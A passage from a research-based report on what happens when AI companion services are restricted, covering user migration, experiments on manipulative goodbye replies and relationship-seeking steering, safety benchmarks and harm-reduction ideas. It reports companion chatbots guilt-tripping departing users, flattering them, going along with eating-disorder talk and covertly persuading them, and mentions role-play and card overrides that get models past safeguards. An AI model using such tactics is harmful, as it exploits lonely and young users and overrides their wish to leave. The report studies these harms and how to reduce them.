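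The researchers matched usernames to follow some people across the move. Those who moved had been much more active than average on Reddit, and they typically posted less afterwards, by about 43 per cent in the Trump community and 31 per cent in the incel one. Average posting per member still rose because casual members had left. Posting fell most among the people who had posted most, though some of that fall would have happened without a ban, since unusually busy months tend to be followed by quieter ones.

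The researchers also used software to rate the toxicity of posts mentioning the groups that each community was fixated on, such as leftists or women. In the Trump community, the share of these posts rated toxic rose by 42 per cent immediately after the move. In the incel community, it did not change significantly. Even in the Trump community, the number of toxic posts about these groups probably fell by more than a third, because there were so many fewer posts (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). That calculation assumes that members mentioned the groups as often as before, but they mentioned them less.

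So, at least by this measure, the new site's posts were worse on average, but it had less harmful language in total. Software that rates words cannot tell whether members were planning to harass somebody. The study also followed only the communities' public websites. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) notes that many banned users go to less public places such as Telegram, where researchers can't easily track them. It also cites research on Parler, a fringe social network. After Amazon stopped hosting Parler, its users did not reduce their overall use of fringe platforms, because others were available.

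People who leave an online service may return if they have no good alternative. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites a study of academics who tried to move from Twitter to its rival Mastodon after Elon Musk bought Twitter. They returned because Mastodon did not suit them.

Averages can also hide a minority that reacts badly. In 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 communities at once. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that 15.6 per cent of the affected users left Reddit. Those who stayed became 4.1 per cent less toxic on average, but about 5 per cent of users became much more toxic. If a few companion users reacted to a ban by moving to something far more harmful, a survey of the typical user would miss them.

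*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that after Reddit banned two communities hostile to women, some former members joined a forum for people trying to give up such beliefs. For those members, the ban seems to have had the effect its supporters hope for.

### Replika and GPT-4o

Users can lose a companion even when the service stays online. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority prohibited Replika from using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka, the company behind the app, responded by removing erotic role-play without warning users. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that roughly half of Replika's users had designated their companion as a romantic partner, and that some described a loss like the end of a human relationship. De Freitas (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update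 at Replika AI*, found that customers felt as if their old companion had gone and a different one had taken its place.

Other users had wanted less sexual content. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined reviews on Google's app store and found that complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot fell significantly after the change. Such complaints had never exceeded 2.97 per cent of reviews. But reviews are a rough measure, because people who stopped using the app would have had no new behaviour to report.

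The break-even rule assumes that nothing changes for people who stay with the same source, but many of the users who stayed with Replika were hurt. The company could have reduced this harm by giving notice, or by letting existing users keep the feature while withholding it from new ones.

*Me and My Bot* (2026) reports that Luka later reversed course, so the episode cannot show where users would have settled if the restriction had lasted. It also found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8 per cent of posts about relationships in Reddit's companion communities, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. People may prefer not to discuss sex in public, but the figures are consistent with De Freitas's finding that users mourned the companion, not just a feature.

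When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that some people had come to treat as a companion, users lost access to the model. They could not keep a copy because OpenAI had not published the weights, but they could still move the companion's name, instructions and old conversations to a different model.

Whether that would feel like the same companion depends on the user. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of an MIT Media Lab paper on five online communities, reports that distress depends less on the technical change than on how the user interprets it. Many users distinguish the companion from the company or model that hosts it. These users have a reason to move their companion to another service or to their own computer, but users who believe their companion was GPT-4o itself do not.

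### Where Character.AI's users went

In late 2025, after several lawsuits over harm to young users, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives, and the developers of small companion sites went there to recruit them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and role-play sites and interviewed four developers for *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). On many of the sites, the only age check was a tick box, and some offered characters built around self-harm or abuse.

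One of the four developers ran Seewa AI, a site with nearly 400 users that he had built alone in three weeks. The site told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but he could read all of them. He had also set up the site to email people who had been away for several days, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" The developer of another site, HereHaven, said that its core users were aged roughly 16 to 25 and that he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI.

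In some ways, these sites were worse than the service the teenagers had lost. They had the same commercial incentive to keep users, but they had fewer staff to notice a user in danger, and their owners might read users' conversations. A locally run model has no site owner who could read the conversations, but it also has no staff to notice a user in danger.

OpenCharacter comes closest to a model run at home. Its developer, Minh Luong, said that it had 100,000 users and that the first of them came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". Users could attach their own models, including open-weight ones with their safeguards removed. But the conversations still passed through the site, and Luong read many of them, so users who chose an open-weight model for freedom gained no privacy.

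According to Luong, the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the site, while the top 1 per cent spent three to four hours. On those figures, the top 1 per cent would account for about 6 to 8 per cent of all time spent there. A rule that affected only these users would therefore leave more than nine-tenths of the hours unchanged.

These sites remain small compared with Character.AI. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* quotes an investor who put Character.AI's audience at about 20 million a month in 2024. Even if every OpenCharacter user had come from Character.AI, they would amount to half of 1 per cent of that audience. The Bureau's journalists looked for sites that recruited former Character.AI users, so their report shows that such moves happen but not that they are typical. It does not count the teenagers who stopped, got past the age check or turned to an ordinary chatbot.

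That last group could be large, because most teenagers shut out of Character.AI probably already knew of another chatbot they could talk to. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, includes a 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. Only 8 per cent had ever used a companion app, but 79 per cent had used either a companion or a general AI assistant. Of those who had, 22 per cent had talked to one about their feelings or problems.

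### Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia

Chub AI is a service where people share and talk to characters, many of them sexual. It blocked its explicit characters in Australia in July 2025. When eSafety began pressing companion services about how they protected children, Chub AI chose to block all Australian visitors from 1 October. Before the full block, Australians who searched for some characters saw a notice that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN".

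The advice shows how weak a location-based block can be when the company does not want to keep people out. After Pornhub's blocks, about 46 per cent of the time spent on the site continued, mainly through VPNs, according to Brown and colleagues. If Chub AI's users behaved the same way, nearly half of their time on the service would have continued, but nobody has published a figure, and they may have differed from Pornhub's users in age and technical skill.

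In eSafety's survey, only 0.4 per cent of children had ever used Chub AI, which is about 10,000 children across Australia. The estimate is rough because it rests on about eight children in the sample. Because of the regulator's questions, those users lost access to a service that had no staff dedicated to safety and did not direct people to help when they mentioned self-harm.

Chub AI's users could also switch to a home model unusually easily. Hobbyists had adapted and publicly shared every model on the service, although the company had further altered 56 per cent of them. An Australian who had liked a model the company had not altered could in principle download it, save the character's description and continue at home with much the same companion. In that case, the block would have changed little except who could see the conversation.

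Other companies in eSafety's inquiry took less drastic steps. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026, and Chai ended free access in Australia by March. A subscription is a modest obstacle for an adult but a larger one for a child without a bank card, and it does not require an identity document. It also makes the company depend more on users who are attached enough to pay.

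### Moves to home computers

None of these studies and reports counts how many people moved from a restricted companion service to a locally run model. The evidence that anyone has done so is anecdotal. 404 Media reported in 2024 that many people frustrated by the filters on Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT were building their own chatbots from open models on sites such as Chub AI. It added that these sites tended to require more technical skill. A former analyst at the research company Graphika told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that some users were forming communities to teach one another how to build chatbots beyond the reach of laws and safeguards.

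The better measured cases suggest that such moves are uncommon at first. Pornhub's users went to the next-largest sites, and dark-web buyers went to the busiest surviving market. By analogy, most people who leave a companion app should end up on another large app. Installing a model at home takes more effort than any move researchers have measured, so a smaller share of users will probably do it. But those who do are likely to be heavy users, as in the dark-web and Reddit studies, so their share of the harm could be much larger than their share of users.

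Measuring this would be difficult. A browsing panel like the one Brown and colleagues used could record a visit to a website that hosts models, but not what the user did after downloading one. Download figures include people who delete the file after an hour and people who never wanted a companion. The most direct method would be to recruit an app's users before a restriction and ask them a year later what they talk to, for how long, and how they are doing.

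### Whether the new sources were riskier

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) provide the best comparison of hosted platforms with unmodified models. They put 5,000 questions to characters on 16 popular platforms, including Character.AI and Chub AI. The questions covered 16 kinds of risk, such as illegal activity, false beliefs and dangerous information. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human judges in 85 per cent of a sample of 500.

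On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 17.7 per cent for ten general-purpose baseline models. Seven of the ten were open-weight: two versions of Qwen, two of Llama, and one each of Phi, Gemma and Mistral. The other three were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every baseline had an unsafe-answer rate below 25 per cent, while the safest platform's rate was just under 39 per cent, so all seven open-weight models gave unsafe answers less often than any hosted platform.

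At least one of those models would fit on an ordinary home computer. Mistral's model has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 3.5 GB when compressed to four bits each, within the 6 GB of graphics memory that SillyTavern's developers recommend. Someone who left a character platform for the unmodified model could well get fewer unsafe answers than before, so k in the break-even rule can be below 1 for some people who move to a home model.

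However, Wei and colleagues tested the baselines without a character, and a person who wants a companion will add one. Role-play is a known way to get a model past its safeguards. Cruel or corrupt characters had rates of unsafe answers about 13 percentage points above their platform's average, and humble or optimistic ones about 10 points below it. Even the humble characters would still have given unsafe answers to more than half of the questions on an average platform. A gentle character is clearly not enough to make a platform as safe as the baselines, but the study cannot separate the effect of role-play itself from the effect of the platforms' own models and instructions.

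Testing the same open model with and without a character card would separate the effect of the role from the effect of the platforms' own changes. A third test, on a model with its safeguards removed, would show what happens to people who use such models. If the role accounts for most of the gap, a companion run at home will be about as unsafe as a hosted one. If the platforms' changes account for it, people who run an unmodified model at home will keep much of the baseline's safety advantage.

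The test also provides little evidence about emotional manipulation. It consists of single questions, each in a new conversation, so it mostly measures whether a character will help with a harmful request. This applies even to the "persuasion and manipulation" category, in which the platforms did especially badly, with a median of about 80 per cent unsafe answers. The 16 platforms were also among the most popular of their kind, each with at least about half a million visits a month, and nobody has put the same questions to sites the size of Seewa AI.

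## What manipulative companion models do to users

The safety scores of character platforms count harmful answers, but the break-even rule requires a measure of harm to people, such as staying longer than they want to, becoming dependent or feeling lonelier. Several experiments have measured some of these harms, mostly in adults with no prior bond to the chatbot. The evidence on people who are already attached comes from surveys and online posts, which are much less able to show whether the chatbot caused the harm.

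### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first tested how popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai), 37.4 per cent of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which brought the overall rate down to 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Every conversation started afresh, so the audit shows how the apps respond to new users, and the rate could be higher or lower after a year of daily use.

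To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six scripted replies and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
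| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The study's best-known finding, that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages users sent. The time they stayed rose about sixfold at most. Curiosity explained much of the effect of replies that hinted at "one more thing". The other replies made some people angry, and angry people wrote more but did not stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they might with a person.

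The reply that held people longest, "one more thing", barely counts as emotional manipulation in the narrow sense, because it works through curiosity rather than guilt or feigned need. The plea closest to a guilt trip had the smallest effect and may also drive customers away. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one reply and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 for the guilt-laden plea, 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for "one more thing". Competition might therefore discourage guilt trips on commercial apps but not the more effective appeal to curiosity.

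The time lost is small. On average, the five manipulative replies kept people chatting for 44 more seconds. If 37.4 per cent of goodbyes get such a reply, someone who says goodbye once a day loses about 17 seconds a day, or less than two hours a year. The larger worry is the effect on people who care about their companion, which a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar one cannot measure.

De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that a companion that acts distressed appeals to the user's wish to care for others. An attached user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need her. He predicts that pleas will keep people longer as their attachment grows. Experiments so far offer little support for this. Talking for 15 minutes instead of five made no difference, but that test used only a "one more thing" appeal, which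 does not depend on sympathy, and ten extra minutes are unlikely to create a bond.

### A model set to five strengths

The best evidence on how attachment develops comes from two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. No company stood to gain from keeping the participants as users.

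A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers added a further list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one of these layers:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal internal activity at that layer, v is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. The researchers trained v on pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Adding v makes the first kind more likely, and subtracting it the second. At λ = 1 the model was very warm, joked, spoke of its own feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the relationship. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The trials also used −0.5 and 0.5.

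A character card would have been a simpler way to make the model warm, but users can talk a model out of a written role. In simulated conversations where the user asked the model halfway through to change its manner, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while models strongly steered through internal changes shifted by less than 0.25. Altering a model internally can therefore give it a manner that users cannot easily change by asking.

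In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

### Liking less and wanting more

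Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and come to like the cold ones better. They did not find the warm models any more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. People with warm models scored 6 points higher on average than those with cold ones. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm model were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their sense that the model understood them had declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people develop some addictions,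 coming to want a thing more while enjoying it less.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending rather than a craving that builds with use. The trial's one behavioural test was also less clear. Participants could take a little extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did, but people with warm models were no more likely to do so overall than people with cold ones.

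For 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. That implies a rate of roughly 25 per cent with warm models and 21 per cent with cold ones, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm model would probably have shown it with a cold one too. For people who discuss personal matters with a warm model, the estimate is one more in every 11.

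After a month, there was no measurable difference between people with warm models and people with cold ones in emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The margin of error for emotional health ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so any average effect on it was very small. Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month.

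The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session trial, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same, which would mean that personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. That comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

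The participants also used the model far less than heavy users do. Their twenty conversations of five to ten minutes totalled 100 to 200 minutes, less than the most active 1 per cent of OpenCharacter's users spend on the site in a single day, according to its developer. The trial is good evidence that light use does little harm to an average adult within a month, but it cannot rule out serious harm to a few people or to those who talk for hours.

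### Why potency is a poor guide

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they go beyond what users expect from a machine. The trials tested only five strengths, so the true peak could lie somewhat to either side of 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model matched a strength of about 0.28, already fairly close to the strength at which attachment peaked.

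This makes the iron law of prohibition even harder to apply to companion models. Suppose a ban did push users towards more intense characters on home computers. Past a certain level of intensity, the average person might talk to those characters less. A company that adjusts its app to lengthen conversations has a reason to stop near that level, but a hobbyist who wants the most passionate character possible may go past it.

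But the curve is an average for the general public. People who join forums to share intense characters may be most attracted to a strength that puts other people off. The trials didn't test this, because participants couldn't choose their own setting. Attachment is also only one kind of harm. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose steadily with strength, from 36.9 per cent at −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. A very intense companion could therefore create less attachment than a moderate one and still be worse for someone who asks it whether to leave her job.

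The trials varied warmth, not guilt or feigned need. The farewell experiment compared tactics but did not test mild and strong versions of the same one, so it is unknown how the effect of a guilt trip changes with its strength.

### Companions compared with other activities

The relationship-seeking trials compared relationship-seeking chatbots with cold ones, so they cannot show whether people would have been better off doing something other than talking to a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who finished the 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after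 one and two weeks, but not after three.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. This was their own impression, and a separate measure of social health showed no such link. With about 78 people in each group, the trial was probably too small to detect an effect below about 0.45 standard deviations, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Participants received bonuses for daily use, so their regular use isn't evidence of how habit-forming Replika is.

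Other experiments have found benefits. De Freitas summarises work in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief returned with each day's conversation but did not build up over a week. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Each conversation may therefore relieve a user's loneliness without reducing it over time. The mood benefits in the trials by Kirk and colleagues similarly faded.

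A companion could also harm its user by slowly changing what they believe. The closest experiment concerns politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas the single open conversation moved it by 21.

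This is mildly reassuring about hidden instructions, such as the one in the invented character card, which has a gentle listener hint that the user's friends don't understand her. Covert influence may be weak because it only works when the relevant subject comes up. But a user may mention her friends every day, far more often than people usually discuss an economic policy. She may also have nobody else to tell her that the companion is wrong about them, while she could easily hear other views on the economy.

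### Heavy users and teenagers

Studies of people who already use companions cover much longer periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so at the end. Those who used it intensively at the end spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

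The link is small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The direction is also uncertain, because later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being were all measured in the same survey. Suppose a man moves to a new city halfway through the year, sees fewer friends, feels worse and talks to Character.AI in the evenings. The survey would record the same pattern as if the chatbot had isolated him. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start, which accounts for people who were already unhappy when they joined the study but not for people whose lives got worse during it.

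Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Intensive users were less likely to return, so the study may have lost many of the people most at risk. Of the 439 who did return, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether, although heavy users were less likely to have quit.

Experienced users also bring their habits to a new system. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions. If that also happens outside the study, a person who loses an app may become attached again even if the replacement isn't especially manipulative. It also means two users can have quite different experiences with the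 same model file.

According to De Freitas, an interview study of 14 Replika users found that they talked to it daily, for anything from minutes to hours, and that some kept the app open while they worked. He also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 13 per cent used AI companions every day and a third had chosen one over a real person for an important conversation. Companions may be replacing people, or these teenagers may have had no suitable person to talk to.

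Teenagers describe both benefits and harms from using chatbots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. Some writers turned to a chatbot because their parents were unavailable or their friends did not know how to respond. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to confess to a crush. Others described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends, and one had a panic attack when the site was down.

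Guilt did not explain the results of the farewell experiment, but it does appear in these accounts. One user reported that a character seemed upset whenever they mentioned going away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real. De Freitas's account of caregiving predicts such guilt, which is close to the harm that worries people most about manipulative companions. But the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overreliance, and teenagers who lost interest in a companion after a month had little reason to write about it, so the researchers cannot say how common such guilt is.

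### People who design their own companion

Most of the evidence on existing users comes from hosted services, whose owners usually profit when people stay. The relationship-seeking trials show that attachment to an open-weight model can grow without that profit motive. But the trials used a model with 70 billion parameters, which needs about 35 GB of memory even when each parameter is compressed to four bits. Most home computers cannot run it well, and a smaller model may be less engaging.

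None of these studies looks separately at people who write their own character cards and run the model at home, so the results may not apply to them. Unlike the trial participants, home users can adjust their companion whenever they like. They may settle on the strength that makes them most attached, or they may notice that they are tired of the companion and tone it down. The decline in liking over four weeks could therefore lead home users to use the companion less, or to keep searching for a character that feels new again.

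Writing the card might protect her from manipulation, because she would recognise a plea that she had scripted herself. But some of the teenagers said they felt guilty even though they knew the chatbot was artificial, so recognising the script may not be enough. The model may also depart from the role it is given. One Character.AI user set up a character as a parent, but the character kept turning the relationship sexual. Someone who writes a card for an easygoing friend may still get a jealous one, because the model fills in whatever the card leaves out.

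## Harm-reduction measures for locally run companions

Nobody can force a home user to make her companion safer, but other people create most of what she runs, including the chat program, the model and often the character card. They could make the safer choice the easiest. The table pairs the main measures with the drug services they most resemble.

| Measure | Who would supply it | Closest drug service | Where the match fails |
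|---|---|---|---|
| Safer default settings | Developers of chat programs and models | Clean needles | A clean needle prevents infection whatever the drug, but a character card can override a default |
| Published tests | Researchers, volunteers, hosts | Drug checking | One test covers every copy of a file, but the result varies with the card and the user |
| Filter on the user's machine | Researchers, program developers | Supervised consumption site | Staff can treat a visitor, but a filter can only block or flag text |
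| Turning down a trait | Researchers, model developers | Buprenorphine, which has a partial effect | A partial reduction can make people more attached |
| Session limits and exit buttons | Program developers | Daily dispensing of methadone | The pharmacist controls the next dose, but the user controls the next session |
| Offline crisis information | Program developers, health services | Take-home naloxone | The harm is seldom a single event that someone can reverse |
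| Peer support | Users, charities | Mutual-help groups | Companion forums also recommend new characters |
| Non-manipulative companion | Authors of models and cards | Methadone | It may not satisfy the wish for one particular character |

### Safer defaults

A chat program's default prompt affects everyone who never changes it. The default in SillyTavern's *Prompts* guide is a single sentence instructing the model to write the character's next reply in a fictional chat with the user, and it doesn't mention the user's welfare. The developers could add an instruction to accept goodbyes and speak well of the user's friends. According to the guide, models follow instructions about what to do more easily than instructions about what to avoid, so this wording should work better than an instruction not to guilt-trip the user.

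HumaneBench, a test by the Silicon Valley group Building Humane Technology, gives some reason to expect a benefit from telling models to put humane principles first. Researchers gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as unhealthy attachment, and Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that many models scored higher with that instruction. But most became harmful when told to disregard the user's well-being, and only four kept their safeguards under pressure.

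In a locally run companion, the character card can contradict the program's instructions. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) explains that a card can contain its own system prompt, which replaces the program's unless the card's author chooses to combine the two. A card can also add instructions after the conversation history, where models usually give them more weight. A program could show the user any such override before the first conversation.

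A new default prompt would help less for someone who has been talking to the same character for months. According to SillyTavern, changing the main prompt has a limited effect on an existing conversation because the model continues in the style of the earlier messages.

Developers already make such choices. vegu-ai's *system prompts* describes another local program with separate "Normal" and "Uncensored" sets of prompts. *DWK SP0.02*, a role-play preset, expressly permits violence, dark themes and unhappy endings. Adding a gentle preset would take little work, but volunteers would have to agree to it, and SillyTavern has more than 300 contributors.

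Model developers can also make role-play training safer. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 models to play particular roles and found that the training made them less safe, especially for villainous roles. They proposed a training method that teaches the role while preserving more of the model's safeguards. Their study concerns safety in general, so it doesn't show whether the method would stop a jealous character from pressuring its user.

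### Testing models and cards

Copies of a model file are identical, so one laboratory's test result applies to everyone who has that file, whereas a drug-checking service has to test each new batch. Testing a model also need not require a large organisation. The Decoder reports that one researcher, Sam Paech, created a test of how readily models feed a user's delusions. In 2025 the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 received a safety score of 22.4 on it, while the best closed models scored over 86.

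Unlike the chemicals in a powder, a model's replies depend on the character card and the user. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of general-purpose models, found that they set fewer boundaries as users became more vulnerable. A label based on conversations with a contented test user could therefore understate the risk to a lonely user.

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what people run at home. They used GPT-4o to write 1,300 combinations of a user, a matching character card and a situation, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. One model played the user and tried to elicit the harmful behaviour, while another played the companion and was not told the purpose of the test. The conversations lasted one, three, five or seven exchanges.

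Across ten models, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8 per cent after one exchange to 28.1 per cent after seven. Of the seven-exchange conversations that became unsafe, 84 per cent did so later than the first reply, so a test of single questions would have missed most of them. The average unsafe rate ranged from 7.0 to 43.2 per cent among the five open-weight models and from 3.8 to 40.6 per cent among the five closed ones. Choosing a different open-weight model could therefore make a home companion much safer.

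Liao and colleagues also report that the five safest models had an unsafe rate of 9.5 per cent on harms specific to relationships (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity), compared with 6.4 per cent on the other nine kinds of harm. Infidelity accounts for almost all of that gap. The other three relationship harms average about 6.5 per cent, so for these models a good general safety score may be a better guide to manipulation than the overall comparison suggests.

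The open-weight models in this test were general-purpose ones, not the role-play versions that hobbyists publish. Qwen3-32B, which had the highest unsafe rate, needs about 16 GB of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Many home users run smaller models. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of the entries in its count of altered models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Other evaluations from 2026 cover closed models and commercial apps. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight closed models. In each conversation, a model played one of four users. In most conversations, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it or came to depend on it. When all three tendencies escalated together, six of the eight models encouraged them significantly more than in ordinary conversations.

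That result comes from the researchers' main AI judge. A second AI judge scored the same conversations and ranked the eight models in the same order, but it reached the opposite conclusion on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. An exact manipulation score on a label would therefore be more precise than the test can support.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with nine simulated users who had problems such as depression or an eating disorder. In 1,674 exchanges, 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies were harmful. The rate reached 62.5 per cent when users with eating disorders talked about making up for what they had eaten. Replika mostly expressed curiosity and care and almost never disapproval, so the harm often came from going along with the user, which a test for guilt trips alone would miss.

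In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the design of five companion apps. They recorded themselves following a script in each app, including paying for a subscription and cancelling it, and analysed 13,984 user reviews. All five apps had substantial "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. HiWaifu, for example, plays a full-screen advertisement whenever a user opens a chat and suggests similar characters whenever the user closes one. The developer of a locally run companion with no shop or subscription has no reason to include either feature.

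### Filters on the user's machine

A filter is a second model that checks each reply before the user sees it. Liao and colleagues built one, CompanionGuard, by training an 8-billion-parameter safety model on the conversations that had gone wrong in their test. It correctly classified 73.5 per cent of 857 new examples. Its published scores imply that it missed about 26 per cent of the harmful examples and flagged about 27 per cent of the harmless ones.

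Users would find those error rates hard to tolerate. If 20 of every 1,000 replies were harmful, the filter would catch about 15 of them and interrupt the user over about 265 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate might be lower in everyday use, because the harmless examples in the test all came from conversations that were about to turn harmful.

The filter was also weaker on manipulation than on control, scoring 46 and 78 respectively on a 0-to-100 scale that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Its overall score for spotting harm fell from 77 to 59 on real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) had collected 2,123 of these for *AICompanionBench* and tested 20 models as detectors. Even the stronger models struggled with manipulation and raised false alarms about harmless chats. Detection is difficult partly because the text alone doesn't always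 show whether the user asked for a jealous reply.

A filter model of this size takes about 4 GB when compressed, which leaves little room for the companion on a 6 GB graphics card. A program could instead run the filter after the conversation and show the user a weekly count of how often her companion objected to her leaving. This would avoid interruptions, and an occasional false alarm would matter less.

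### Turning down a trait

The steering technique that Kirk and colleagues used to make a model warmer or colder could also reduce flattery in a home companion. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small enough to run on many home computers. Strong steering can make a model's writing incoherent, but adjusting only three attention heads, small components that pass information between words, largely avoided this in their tests. Compared with adjusting other parts of the model, it gave the best balance between controlling a trait and keeping the text coherent in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

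The six traits included sycophancy but not jealousy or guilt, and no users talked to the adjusted models. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed even when a model's writing became incoherent, so a hobbyist who publishes a gentler model should read its replies as well as check its scores.

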